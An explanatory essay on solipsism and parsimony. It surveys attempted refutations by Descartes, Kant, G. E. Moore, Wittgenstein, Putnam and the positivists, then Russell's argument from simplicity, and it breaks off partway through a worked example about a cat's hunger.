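# Does parsimony favour an external world over solipsism? Simplicity, evidence and the reports of other people

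## Solipsism, its rivals and the kinds of simplicity

Solipsism (from the Latin *solus ipse*, "oneself alone") is the view that nothing exists except one's own mind. No great philosopher has espoused it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*. Philosophers keep returning to it because it threatens anyone who, like René Descartes in the seventeenth century, starts from the contents of their own mind and looks for a secure way to infer anything beyond them. Bertrand Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, thought that nobody could refute solipsism or sincerely believe it. An alternative to refuting it is to ask whether the simplest account of one's experience includes an external world. The answer depends on what exactly the solipsist denies and on what "simplest" means.

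The most austere solipsist accepts only a stream of experience, the sequence of one's own conscious sights, sounds, aches, moods and thoughts. Schwitzgebel and Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, call this radical solipsism. It allows no material objects, no other minds, "not even a hidden unconscious side of myself". Wide solipsism adds only an unconscious part of one's own mind. If a forgotten name comes back after an hour, the wide solipsist can suppose that the unconscious stored it in the meantime, but the radical solipsist can't, because radical solipsism accepts nothing outside conscious experience.

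Neither version implies that one controls what one experiences. Schwitzgebel and Moore describe an attempt to draw the queen of clubs from a pack of cards by force of will, which produced the ten of diamonds. A solipsist can accept this result, because the colours one sees with closed eyes are just as hard to control, and nobody takes them for objects.

*The solipsism debates* (2008), a chapter of *The Cambridge History of Philosophy 1870–1945*, contains both "I alone exist", which is a claim about what there is, and "For all it is possible to know, only I exist", which is a weaker claim about knowledge. The second claim is compatible with the existence of other people. Good evidence that an external world probably exists would be a reason to reject the first claim, radical solipsism, but it would not persuade someone who accepts the second because they think knowledge requires certainty.

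According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sole survivor of a nuclear war might truly believe "I am the only mind which exists" while standing in a ruined but real city, and still not be a solipsist. The entry reserves that word for someone who can attach no meaning to experiences other than their own. Simplicity cannot be used to assess that doctrine, since nobody can weigh a hypothesis against a rival that means nothing.

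### Two questions, four answers

Whether there is an external world and whether there are other minds are separate questions, and every pair of answers is at least consistent.

| | Other minds exist | Only one's own mind exists |
|---|---|---|
| **A world exists independently of one's mind** | External-world realism with other minds (the ordinary view) | Solipsism about minds |
| **No such world exists** | Pluralist idealism | Solipsism, radical or wide |

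External-world realism is the view that a world exists independently of one's mind and is roughly as it appears. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller, who disagree about whether realism is true, define it a little differently, as the view that there is an external physical world "that we all inhabit" and in which laws of physics hold. Materialists and dualists are both realists in this sense, and differ only over whether observers are something fundamental in addition to matter. But the words "we all" imply that there are other people, so one has to leave them out to keep that question separate from whether there is an external world.

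Solipsism about minds is the view that a physical world with other human bodies exists, but only oneself has experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* presents it as a sceptical worry that a demon or mad scientist may have made everyone else an automaton that moves much as one does but feels nothing. Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, describes a similar case, the "lonely being", who has an ordinary body and lives in an ordinary physical environment. The people around this being are projections with no mental life, designed by a post-human artificial intelligence and indistinguishable from real people by sight, hearing, touch and smell. In one version the designers have since died out, leaving one mind in a world where the chemistry and the landscape are as they seem.

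Helton calls the projections "faux-folk" and distinguishes them from philosophical zombies. A zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that lacks consciousness. Most philosophers think a zombie would still have beliefs and desires, whereas faux-folk have neither. Helton also argues that faux-folk cannot be exact duplicates of people, because on most plausible views of how minds depend on bodies, an exact duplicate of a sentient person would be sentient too.

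Pluralist idealism is the reverse combination, in which many minds exist but no mind-independent physical world does. Russell described people who think it reasonable to accept experiences, their own or anyone else's, but unreasonable to believe in events that nobody experiences. They accept what others tell them and reject lifeless matter. McQueen and Müller note that some idealists have also appealed to simplicity, offering their view as a parsimonious solution to the mind-body problem.

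Russell (1935), in *Religion and Science*, held that anyone who admits minds other than their own must also admit "the whole astronomical universe", because the evidence is equally strong in both cases. If so, pluralist idealism is consistent, but there is no good reason to hold it. Helton (2022), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, suggests that scepticism about the external world may be two problems that need separate solutions, one for the knowledge that depends on other minds and one for the knowledge that does not. Both could be right, since Russell argues from other minds to matter, while Helton doubts that an argument for matter will also establish that other minds exist.

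### Why a brain in a vat is not alone

Discussions of solipsism often drift towards the deceiver hypothesis, that something outside one's mind causes misleading experiences. Descartes imagined this deceiver as a demon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* suggests that most philosophers now prefer a brain in a vat because the demon needs mysterious, unexplained powers. In Chalmers's *The matrix as metaphysics* (2005), the brain floats in a vat in a scientist's laboratory. A giant computer simulation of a world supplies it with the inputs that an embodied brain would receive, and the brain's outputs go back into the simulation. Everything seems normal to the brain.

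The brain-in-a-vat scenario includes an external world and at least one other mind, since it contains a brain, a vat, a laboratory, a computer and a scientist. It casts doubt only on realism's claim that the world is roughly as it appears. Chalmers argues that it doesn't do even that, because a brain that has always been in the vat has largely correct beliefs about its world. The radical solipsist also cannot mean it literally when comparing life to a dream. An ordinary dream has a sleeper, and even a dream without one seems to need some unconscious part of the mind to make it up, which only the wide solipsist can posit.

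The confusion matters because an argument against one position may not work against the other. Schwitzgebel and Moore complain that philosophers who argue from explanation against scepticism mostly target deceivers and ignore radical solipsism. An argument that real tables explain one's experience better than a computer does compares two external causes, so it doesn't address the radical solipsist, who proposes no cause at all. Conversely, Schwitzgebel and Moore aim in their own experiments to show that something exists besides one's stream of experience, but they grant that it might be a demon, "an ectoplasmic computer", or an unconscious part of oneself.

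### Common ground, and what to ask for

Solipsists and realists accept the same data, the stream of experience and its patterns. When one seems to move one's eyes to the left, the visual field shifts to the right. When one seems to see a ball and reach for it, one feels something round. A realist explains the match between sight and touch by positing an actual ball. A solipsist can appeal to a law of experience, a regularity that links one experience to another with nothing unexperienced in between.

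Schwitzgebel and Moore also list the tools a solipsist may consistently use: introspection, memory within the period under examination, concepts from any source, and the ordinary rules of reasoning and scientific evaluation, so long as those rules do not assume an external world. They set aside more general doubts about memory and induction. That seems fair, because such doubts damage both sides. Without induction, neither a solipsist nor a realist is justified in expecting the next experience to follow a law.

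From this common ground, one can ask for a proof, an empirical test or a comparison of explanations. A proof would have to show that solipsism contradicts itself or that having experiences at all requires a world. Descartes and Immanuel Kant both attempted one. An empirical test would need some future experience about which solipsism and realism lead to different expectations. A comparison would weigh how well each explains the experiences one already has. Russell took this course in 1912, when he granted that life could be one long dream without contradiction but called that the less simple hypothesis. One can also decline to argue. David Hume recommended a game of backgammon, and Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the wish for a proof was itself a mistake. Since the three requests set different standards, the failure of every known proof would not count against a comparison of explanations.

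### Simpler in what respect?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony from elegance. Parsimony, or entity simplicity, means postulating few things or few kinds of thing. Elegance, or law simplicity, means having few, short and general laws. Another measure, from the theory of computation, is description length, the length of the shortest program that produces given data.

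Different kinds of simplicity can favour different explanations. For example, ten appliances in a kitchen might occasionally go dead at the same moment. They may all depend on one loose wire behind the plaster, which nobody has seen. Or there may be no such wire, and these ten appliances simply tend to fail together.

Entity simplicity favours the theory without the wire, because it posits one thing fewer. Law simplicity favours the theory with the wire, because laws of electricity that hold in every house then account for the failures, whereas the theory without the wire needs a special law for this kitchen. Astronomers faced the same choice when they postulated Neptune before anyone had observed it. By adding one object, they could explain the disturbed orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics.

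Description length can favour different accounts depending on the amount of data. Suppose that a log has one entry for each appliance each time it fails. If ten appliances always fail together, the log has 10*n* entries after *n* failures. A program could instead state once that these ten fail together, and then list one time per failure. If that statement takes up as much room as 18 entries, the program's length is *n* + 18. The log is shorter after one failure (10 against 19), the two are equal after two (20 each), and the program is much shorter after a hundred (118 against 1,000). But the program contains only the rule that the ten fail together, with no reference to a wire, so someone who denies that the wire exists can use the rule just as well.

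Entity simplicity can be measured by counting individuals or kinds. Solipsism has far fewer individuals, since a realist believes in billions of people and vastly more objects, which is why Schwitzgebel and Moore find it odd to call realism the simpler view. On kinds, the result depends on the realist. A dualist accepts two broad kinds of thing, mental and physical, while the solipsist accepts one. A materialist, who counts experiences as physical, also accepts one. Solipsism is then simpler than materialism only in the number of individuals, and David Lewis, an influential defender of parsimony about kinds, recognised "no presumption whatever" in favour of small numbers. The solipsist can answer that everybody already accepts experiences, whereas matter that nobody experiences is a new type of thing, even if the materialist calls both physical. Schwitzgebel and Moore concede that this is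 a lot to add just to explain why a ball feels as round as it looks.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine saw that the dispute was partly about standards of simplicity. *On What There Is* (Quine 1948) compares two ways of describing the same experiences. One uses the most economical concepts for reporting sensations as they come. The other refers to external objects, and treats a round patch seen earlier and a round patch seen later as two views of one penny. The penny is an extra entity, but it makes the whole account far easier to give. Quine wrote that each scheme "has its special simplicity in its own way".

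### Ockham's principle, explanation and probability

Ockham's principle, only loosely connected with the fourteenth-century friar William of Ockham, tells us not to multiply entities beyond necessity. On the more careful version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is rational to prefer the theory that commits us to fewer things, other things being equal. This requires that the rival theories explain the facts equally well. The biologist Kent Holsinger thought that this seldom happens in practice, so the principle applies to few real disputes. Ockham's contemporary Walter of Chatton defended a counter-principle that one must add a fourth thing wherever three are not enough.

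One theory is clearly more parsimonious than another if its commitments form a proper part of the other's. Radical solipsism meets this test against realism, because radical solipsists believe only in their own experiences, while realists believe in those same experiences and in much else. But Ockham's principle favours the more parsimonious theory only when other things are equal, so the argument has to be about whether they are. If a law of experience explains the match between sight and touch as well as a ball does, the principle favours doing without the ball, but it does not apply if the law merely records the match.

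Philosophers choose between rival theories by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Physicists reason this way when they infer that electrons exist. The method can lead to things that nobody has observed or could observe, whereas simple induction goes only from a run of cases to more of the same. Simple induction on one's own experiences therefore yields only further experiences, so anyone who starts from them and wants to reach an external world or another mind needs something like an inference to the best explanation.

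Probability theory gives the comparison a sharper form. The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before one considers the evidence. Its likelihood is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis H, P(E | H) is its likelihood on the evidence E, P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Suppose the loose wire has a prior of 10 per cent and ten unrelated faults share the remaining 90 per cent. Suppose too that the probability of a joint failure on a given evening is 1 in 100 with the wire and 1 in 100,000 without it. One joint failure then raises the probability of the wire to about 99 per cent. A hypothesis with a much lower prior than its rival can therefore end up more probable, provided the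 rival makes the evidence improbable enough.

Simplicity usually enters through the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Harold Jeffreys held that simpler laws have greater prior probability. He proposed the formula 2 to the power −*k* for this probability, where *k* is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. This rule is about laws and gives no reason to think that a world with fewer things in it is more probable.

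A claim can never be less probable than one that asserts the same and more, so "my experiences exist" is at least as probable as "my experiences exist and so does a world". This does not make radical solipsism more probable than realism, because the radical solipsist also asserts that nothing else exists, which the realist denies. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, distinguishes an agnostic razor, on which one refrains from asserting the extra entity, from an atheistic razor, on which one asserts that it does not exist. The argument from probability supports only the agnostic razor. It may help someone who claims not to know whether there is a world, but a radical solipsist still has to show that "nothing else exists" is more probable than "something else exists".

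## Whether logic alone can rule solipsism out

To refute solipsism conclusively, a philosopher would have to deduce, from premises a solipsist accepts, that something exists besides the solipsist's own mind. Kant called it a "scandal to philosophy" that nobody had done this and that people therefore had to take the existence of things outside them on faith. He believed he had given the only possible proof. Descartes had already offered a different one, and several twentieth-century philosophers instead looked for a fault in the language used to state solipsism.

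### Descartes and the God who does not deceive

In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes set aside every belief he could doubt until only his own existence as a thinking thing remained. Among his thoughts he found the idea of a perfect God. He argued that only a perfect being could have caused this idea, so God exists. He also held that God gave people a natural tendency to believe that a public world corresponds to their private ideas. This would be a deception if there were no such world, and a perfect God would not deceive anyone, so Descartes concluded that the world exists.

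Proving that God exists would be enough to refute solipsism, since God is something other than Descartes. He needs the remaining steps of this argument only to get from God to tables and bodies. The refutation therefore depends on his claim about what could have caused the idea of God, which Schwitzgebel and Moore consider very dubious. Someone who has only drawn wobbly circles can think of a perfect one by imagining the wobbles away, and might arrive at the idea of a perfect being in a similar way. Descartes thought that we need an idea of perfection before we can notice a defect. Even if he was right, a solipsist can say that the idea was always there or has no cause.

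If Descartes's premises were true, they would refute every version of solipsism, because God would be both another mind and an external thing. But a solipsist has no reason to grant them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Descartes's appeal to God's benevolence a "desperate expedient" that few modern philosophers would accept.

### Kant and the order of one's own past

Kant added his Refutation of Idealism to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787. It is a transcendental argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009) explains that such an argument begins with a compelling premise about our thought, experience or knowledge and reasons to something the premise presupposes. Kant's premise is that one is aware of one's own existence in time, and he claimed that this awareness requires perceiving something permanent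 outside oneself.

Schwitzgebel and Moore object that Kant gives no clear argument for this claim. The Kant scholar Paul Guyer reconstructed one from Kant's other writings, and McDonough, in *Defending the Refutation of Idealism*, sets it out in steps that come to roughly this:

1. One has justified beliefs about the order of one's past experiences, for example that a headache came before a meeting.
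2. The experiences do not show their own order. Memories have no timer in the corner, as a sports broadcast does, and one can remember one's fiftieth birthday first and one's fifth afterwards.
3. One must therefore rely on laws that limit the possible orders, such as the law that lighting a fuse causes an explosion.
4. These laws cannot be laws about the mind.
5. So they are laws about things outside the mind, and one must be justified in believing them.

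McDonough identifies the fourth step as the weakest. Guyer defended it by arguing that psychological laws are impossible, which is very hard to show. McDonough argues more modestly that even if such laws exist, a sceptic could not use them to justify a belief about the past. Sceptics who worry about demons and vats accept only evidence that is readily available to them, and nobody has ready knowledge of detailed laws of mental life comparable to Newton's physics.

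A solipsist can reply by appealing to everyday laws of experience that anyone can know, such as that seeming to touch a hot stove comes before the pain and seeming to strike a match comes before the flame. McDonough could ask how one learned these laws without already knowing the order of some past experiences, but the same question arises for fuses and explosions. Schwitzgebel and Moore add that a sense of change might be innate or might come from experiences that overlap in time. Someone who hears a falling pair of notes, for instance, seems to hear which came first without relying on any law.

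Even if the reconstruction succeeds, it shows only that one cannot claim detailed knowledge of one's own mental history while denying all knowledge of an external world. McDonough grants that some people might respond by giving up the claim about their own history. A solipsist who did so could escape Kant's argument.

The philosopher Barry Stroud made this into a general objection, which is the subject of *Transcendental arguments and Stroud's dilemma*. Arguments from how we must think can at most show that we must believe in an independent world. Showing that the world exists requires a further doctrine, such as idealism, on which the world in question depends on how we must think. Kant accepted a doctrine of this kind, so in his view the objects in space that he claimed to prove exist were not things in themselves distinct from us. Kim (2024) reads Kant as having a different aim. On this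 reading, a Kantian refutation is like a debunking argument, in that it uncovers a hidden error in the grounds that attract people to Cartesian scepticism. Uncovering that error could make solipsism less attractive without showing that it is false.

### Moore's hands

In *Proof of an External World*, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1939) disagreed with Kant that there was only one possible proof of the existence of things outside us. He spent most of the lecture on what "outside us" means. He had stared at a white paper star on a black ground, then looked at a white sheet and seen a grey star. Nobody else could have seen that same grey star, and it could not have existed at a time when he was having no experience. The paper star could have existed at such a time. On Moore's definition, a thing is external to my mind if its existing at a certain time does not imply that I was having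 an experience at that time. Another creature's pain is therefore external to my mind too, though nobody could come across it in space.

G. E. Moore held up his hands and said, "Here is one hand," gesturing with the right, "and here is another." He concluded that two hands existed, and so at least two external things. He insisted that this was a rigorous proof because the premise was different from the conclusion, he knew the premise to be true, and the conclusion followed from it. He compared it to settling a quarrel over whether a page contains three misprints by pointing to each of them.

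Schwitzgebel and Moore object that G. E. Moore's proof begs the question, since its premise is incompatible with solipsism. G. E. Moore holds that calling something a hand implies that it could exist while nobody was experiencing it. A solipsist grants only that there is an experience as of a hand, which might, like the grey star, exist only while someone experiences it. In the dispute over misprints, however, both parties already accept that there is a page. The solipsist can also reverse the inference and conclude that there are no hands because there are no external things.

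Moore expected his proof to leave readers dissatisfied. He admitted that he could not prove his premise that he had hands, because he would first have to prove that he was not dreaming, and he could not state all his evidence for being awake. But he held that people can know things they cannot prove. If he was right, someone who knows they have hands also knows that solipsism is false, even if they cannot convince a doubter. Moore's premise, if true, refutes solipsism, but his argument does not help anyone who wonders whether the premise is true. Its main use is therefore against the sceptic's demand that people prove such things before claiming to know them.

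### Wittgenstein's diary

Arguments from meaning are more ambitious in one respect, because they try to show that a solipsist could not even think that only one mind exists. The best known comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* covers it in detail. In Wittgenstein's sense, the words of a private language refer to what only the speaker can know, such as the speaker's immediate sensations, so nobody else could understand it. A diary in code doesn't qualify, because somebody could decipher it.

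Wittgenstein imagines a diarist who wants to record a recurring sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on every day it occurs. Because the sensation is private, the diarist cannot express a definition of "S" and can only define it inwardly, by attending to the sensation while writing the sign. This gives "S" a meaning only if it establishes a correct way of using the sign from then on.

A few days later the diarist writes "S" again. If "S" now means the sort of sensation the diarist is having at that moment, the entry cannot be false, because the same sensation gives "S" its meaning and makes the entry true. Whatever seems correct is then correct, and Wittgenstein concludes that we cannot talk about correctness here at all.

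Defining "S" as the sensation the diarist named earlier assumes that the diarist did name it. But it was always doubtful that attending to something and making a mark amounts to naming it, and remembering having done so cannot remove the doubt. Wittgenstein compares the diarist to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. "S" therefore has no meaning even for the diarist.

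Many philosophers have taken this argument to rest on bad memory, because the diarist can never be sure of having the same sensation again. Their critics replied that people also misremember public words, so the argument would rule out ordinary language too. According to the encyclopedia, the question is whether there was anything definite to remember, so the fallibility of memory is irrelevant. Wittgenstein does allow that "S" would have a use if the diarist found that an instrument showed rising blood pressure whenever "S" seemed the right thing to write. But "S" would then mean something like "my blood pressure is rising", a meaning anyone can learn, and it would no longer matter whether the sensation was really the same each time.

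According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the solipsist needs a language to think "I am the only mind that exists". On this argument, language is public and a public language implies a social setting, so solipsists presuppose the other minds they deny.

The inference from a public language to other people is the most doubtful part of the argument. A Robinson Crusoe isolated from birth could apparently invent signs for the plants and tides around him. Other people could learn these signs, but none need exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this is possible because Crusoe lives in a world independent of his impressions, where there are definite events to remember or forget. So even if Wittgenstein's argument is sound, it does not rule out solipsism about minds, which allows such a physical world. Saul Kripke (1982) offered a stronger reading, on which a person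 means addition by "plus" only if a community accepts them as having passed its tests for using the word. That would require other people, or at least things that behave like them. But the encyclopedia argues that Kripke relies on ideas about facts and rules that Wittgenstein rejected.

The diary argument is a greater threat to the radical solipsist, who has no external world. If the diary sign "S" cannot mean anything, such a solipsist cannot say that a sensation is the same as an earlier one, and so cannot state any of the laws of experience that solipsists offer in place of objects. Schwitzgebel and Moore avoid the problem by letting their solipsist have concepts "arrived at I-know-not-how". Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, denies that the diary argument is cogent.

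Even if the private language argument is sound, it concerns what someone can think or say, and a stream of experience might exist without anyone being able to describe it. Imagine a universe that contains only the experiences of a newborn baby, with no body and no other people. The baby has no language, but radical solipsism would be true of that universe. Unless one can also show that such a universe is impossible, the argument refutes the solipsist's way of stating the view but not the view itself. Some interpreters, among them Gordon Baker in his later work, think that Wittgenstein wanted to show that the idea of a private language is nonsense, not that it is false. On that reading, it is even harder to conclude from his remarks that other things exist.

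### Putnam's brain in a vat

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think "I am a brain in a vat" and be right. He relied on semantic externalism, the theory that what a word refers to depends on more than what happens inside the speaker. To refer to tigers, a speaker needs the right causal contact with them. A lifelong brain in a vat has had none, so its word "tiger" presumably refers to whatever computer pattern produces its tiger-like experiences.

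Briesen (2008), in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, starts from a short version of the argument. The word "tiger" does not refer to tigers when a lifelong brain in a vat uses it. My word "tiger" does refer to tigers, so I am not a lifelong brain in a vat. But I cannot know that my word refers to tigers without assuming that there are tigers, which a sceptic won't grant.

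Briesen adopts the philosopher Olaf Müller's improved version of the argument, which uses brains instead of tigers. If brains exist, my word "brain" refers to them, whatever they are, but the same word used by a lifelong brain in a vat does not, so I am not such a brain. If there are no brains, I am not a brain in a vat either. A lifelong brain in a vat could go through the same proof, which seems to show that the proof is flawed. Briesen answers that the envatted brain's words would be about patterns in the computer, and that its conclusion, understood in that way, would be true.

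The sceptic can get round this by supposing that the brain went into the vat only five minutes ago and that the Earth was destroyed afterwards. The brain learned its words among real brains, tigers and vats, so it can still refer to them. If it now thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is right. This story threatens fewer beliefs than the original one. For example, it does not threaten the belief that a keeper petted the tiger at Berlin Zoo last week. But it does threaten every belief about one's present surroundings, and semantic externalism does not help against it. Briesen turns to inference to the best explanation instead.

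Philosophers disagree about how much Putnam achieved. A common objection is that if his argument worked, we would no longer know what our own words mean. Ludwig (1992) rejects that objection in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it is far from clear what Putnam's argument proves.

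Müller's proof does not show that solipsism is false. Radical solipsists believe that there are no brains, so the second half of the proof applies to them, and they already accept its conclusion. Using Putnam's method against solipsism itself would require a word that solipsists must use but could not have if they were right. "Brain" and "tiger" don't qualify, since solipsists can do without them. The words in "only my experiences exist" don't name natural kinds, and if solipsists are in contact with anything, they are in contact with experiences.

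The story of the recent vat also suggests a reply to Wittgenstein. Suppose someone learned to speak among other people, and five minutes ago everything except that person's mind ceased to exist. If a mind can survive without a body, this person has whatever history a theory of meaning requires, and can now think "Only my mind exists" and be right.

### The positivist dismissal

The logical positivists, whose movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a statement about the world is meaningful only if some possible experience would count for or against it. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who travel to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. They will agree on whether it is there, and on its height and shape, but disagree about whether it exists independently of anyone's mind. Since no observation could settle this,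 Carnap concluded that both philosophical positions lack factual content.

Under positivism, "Nothing exists except my mind" and "A world exists independently of my mind" would both be meaningless, so neither would be true or false. Positivism would therefore end the dispute without refuting solipsism.

The solipsist also need not accept the positivists' standard of meaning. It is hard to say what experience would count for or against the standard itself, and if it is only a recommendation, the solipsist can decline it. The standard seems to exclude statements that people understand, too. "One day there will be no conscious beings anywhere, ever again" describes a situation that nobody could experience, but we know what would make it true. Hans Reichenbach, who was close to the positivists, objected that experience can make one hypothesis more probable than another even if it can never verify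 either.

Verificationism, the view that a claim is meaningful only if we can tell whether it is true, also bears on Kant and Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* lists dependence on it among the standard objections to arguments like Kant's. Stroud thought that arguing from "we must believe in a world" to "there is a world" may require assuming verificationism. But if verificationism is correct, it rules out the sceptic's hypothesis by itself, and the transcendental argument is unnecessary.

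### Telling people that they do not exist

Solipsists also seem to contradict themselves when they tell other people that nobody else exists, or argue for this view, because they are treating those people as existing.

Russell liked to illustrate this with a letter from a philosopher who claimed to be a solipsist and was surprised that there were no others. He described the philosopher in 1927, and in 1948 he named her as Christine Ladd-Franklin, an eminent American logician, and remarked that he found such surprise odd in a logician. In *Two of a Kind*, Trybus compared the story with the surviving letters and found it unfair to her.

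Ladd-Franklin wrote on 21 August 1912 that she was the sole solipsist "so far as I can make out", a phrase Trybus takes to be a pun on the Latin *solus*. In the same sentence she called herself a "Hypothetical Realist". She considered physical objects a good hypothesis, and held that a careful solipsist says "so much is true" but never "no more is true". Of Sober's two razors, hers was the agnostic one. She did not deny that Russell existed, so it was not odd for her to write to him. Russell answered in September that he was inclined to agree with all she said.

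Even a solipsist who denies that anyone else exists need not be wrong. If a caretaker calls into a dark school, "There's nobody here but me!", and this is true, the announcement is pointless because nobody hears it. Similarly, G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining, but I don't believe it", is often true of people, although nobody can sensibly assert it. "I do not exist" must be false whenever anyone thinks it, but a mind that was in fact alone could think "Only I exist" and be right. Such a mind could also regard its apparent conversations as part of its experience, like an argument with a character in a dream.

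Russell pointed out in 1948 that solipsism is a single doctrine only if it is true. If there are many people, each person's solipsism is a different claim, that he or she alone exists. Two people who call themselves solipsists therefore disagree, since each denies that the other exists. At most one of them can be right, but this does not show that neither is. The charge of self-defeat counts against telling others about solipsism or expecting them to adopt it, but it has no bearing on how many minds there are.

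### What a consistent solipsist must still accept

Russell never withdrew his concession that solipsism is logically possible, but in *Human knowledge* (1948) he saw some "frivolous insincerity" in any philosophy that pretends to accept scepticism. He may have been right, since someone who professes solipsism will still step out of the way of a bus and feel hurt by an insult. But this shows only that nobody can live by solipsism, and belief in an external world could be false even if people were unable to give it up.

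Showing that solipsism is possible gives no support to it, because realism is just as free of contradiction. The solipsist must also deal with experiences that nobody chose. Russell wrote to Ladd-Franklin in 1915 that he had no views on solipsism at the time, but did not think so meanly of himself as to suppose that he had created the Kaiser. A solipsist need not claim to have created the Kaiser, but must either accept his appearances in the newspapers as a brute part of experience or find a law that covers them.

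Trybus explains that Russell distinguished a drastic solipsist, who accepts only the experiences of the present moment, from a milder one, who goes beyond them. Russell's logical objections do not refute the drastic solipsist. But without a past, this solipsist has no stream of experience in which sight and touch have regularly matched, and so no patterns to explain.

The milder solipsist believes in future experiences and in past ones that are now forgotten. Russell thought this position had no logical justification, because the principles that lead to these beliefs also lead to the physical events that the solipsist rejects. His argument goes too far if the only principle is simple induction, which never leads to matter, but it is more convincing for forgotten experiences. Suppose I seem to find a shopping list in my own handwriting and cannot remember writing it. If I conclude that I once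 had the experience of writing it, I am explaining a present experience by one I cannot remember. A solipsist who allows this needs a reason why an explanation may appeal to a forgotten experience but not to a pencil. The obvious reason is entity simplicity, since only the pencil would be a new kind of thing, but a realist may fairly ask whether the account without the pencil explains the list equally well.

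## Russell's argument that an external world is simpler

A realist who explains the shopping list by a pencil has to show that the pencil improves the explanation. In *The Existence of Matter*, the second chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell argued that objects like the pencil do improve it. He thought the ordinary belief that independent objects cause our sensations accounts for the facts of one's life more simply than the hypothesis that life is a dream.

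Russell started from what he called sense-data, the colours, shapes, sounds and feelings of hardness of which one is immediately aware. Someone looking at a table can doubt the table but not the brown colour. The question is whether the brown colour is a sign of anything else. A common-sense reason to think so is that a cloth can cover a table completely. If the table were only sense-data, it would then have ceased to exist, and the cloth would be hanging in empty air. Russell did not rest his case on this absurdity, because he held that would-be philosophers "must learn not to be frightened by absurdities".

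Russell also declined to rely on other people's testimony. Ten diners seem to see the same knives and forks, which suggests that the cutlery is there. But other people appear to me only as sights and sounds, and unless I already have reason to believe in objects, the diners may be part of my dream. So any evidence for an external world has to come from patterns in my own experience.

### The hungry cat

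Russell imagines a cat that appears in one part of a room and later in another. If the cat exists all the time, it walked across. If it is only a set of sense-data, it was never anywhere I didn't see it, so it must have sprung into being in the new place. The cat also gets hungry between meals. We understand from our own experience how this happens if the cat goes on existing unseen, but if it doesn't, it would be odd for its appetite to grow as fast during non-existence as during existence. Finally, a cat made of my sense-data cannot be hungry at all. Russell wrote that patches of colour are "as incapable of hunger as a triangle is of playing football", and the only hunger I can sense is my own.

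Russell's points about movement and appetite concern what happens between one appearance of the cat and the next, and they would apply equally to a candle burning down in an empty room. His point about patches of colour supports the further conclusion that the cat feels something. A solipsist about minds could accept that the cat persists but think of it as a machine that runs low on fuel. Russell's next example also concerns minds. He thought that when we hear words and see lips move, it is very difficult to suppose that the words express no thought, since they would if we uttered them ourselves. That is a reason to believe in other minds, but a physical world could contain talking bodies without minds.

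Dreams are an obvious difficulty for Russell's argument, since cats in dreams can also seem hungry. Russell replied that waking life more or less suggests our dreams, and that science can more or less account for them if there is a physical world. A banging door may make a sleeper dream of a naval battle. Schwitzgebel thinks one could just as easily argue the reverse, that if solipsism is true, principles drawn from dreams might account for waking life. Cats and people would then be imperfect projections of me onto a world I imagine, and would behave somewhat as I do because I based them on what I know about myself. He admits that this theory is sketchy, but says the same of the current science of dreams.

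The projection theory might explain why a cat behaves roughly like a person, but it does not explain why the cat is hungry at about six every evening, whether or not I have watched it, and even if I have forgotten when I fed it. Russell's argument depends on this regularity, which dreams mostly lack. A dream cat can be on the bed, then on the roof, then turn into a dog, and nothing in the dream determines how long any of this took.

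### One mind against billions of things

Schwitzgebel also objects that Russell's realist believes in far more things than the solipsist does. He considers Russell's argument very inadequate, but was surprised by how hard it was to find a better one in the literature.

If simplicity means entity simplicity, solipsism is simpler, because Russell accepts the sight of the cat, as the solipsist does, and adds the cat. So his claim that "every principle of simplicity" favours independent objects is too strong. Russell needs law simplicity. He can then defend the cat as one would defend the loose wire in the kitchen, as one more thing that lets general laws replace special ones. The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), rewords Ockham's principle to suit this kind of case. He says we should not complicate *explanations* beyond necessity, because the unnecessary complications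 themselves remain unexplained.

Schwitzgebel also argues that, even if the realist can explain a few coincidences that the solipsist leaves unexplained, the realist's world is so large and detailed that it must contain vastly more unexplained coincidences in total, such as the exact position of every grain of sand. This argument does not depend on counting things. Most of these coincidences make no difference to anyone's experience, and a realist can explain the cat's hunger without specifying any of them. How much they count against realism depends on how one assigns prior probabilities. We can compare the laws on each side without settling that, provided both sides try to account for the same experiences.

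### The same cat, described twice

Suppose I seem to feed the cat at eight in the morning and leave it on the rug. At one o'clock I look in and see it on the windowsill. At six I find it mewing beside its bowl. On Sunday I stay in the room all day and watch it walk from the rug to the window, and it mews at six as usual.

To account for this, a realist has to state something like the following:

1. There is a cat, which at eight is on the rug with a full stomach.
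2. It moves only along unbroken paths, and no faster than cats can run.
3. Its stomach empties at a steady rate, and when it is empty the cat goes to its bowl and mews.
4. When a thing is in front of my open eyes in good light, I have an experience of its shape and colour, which looks larger the nearer the thing is.

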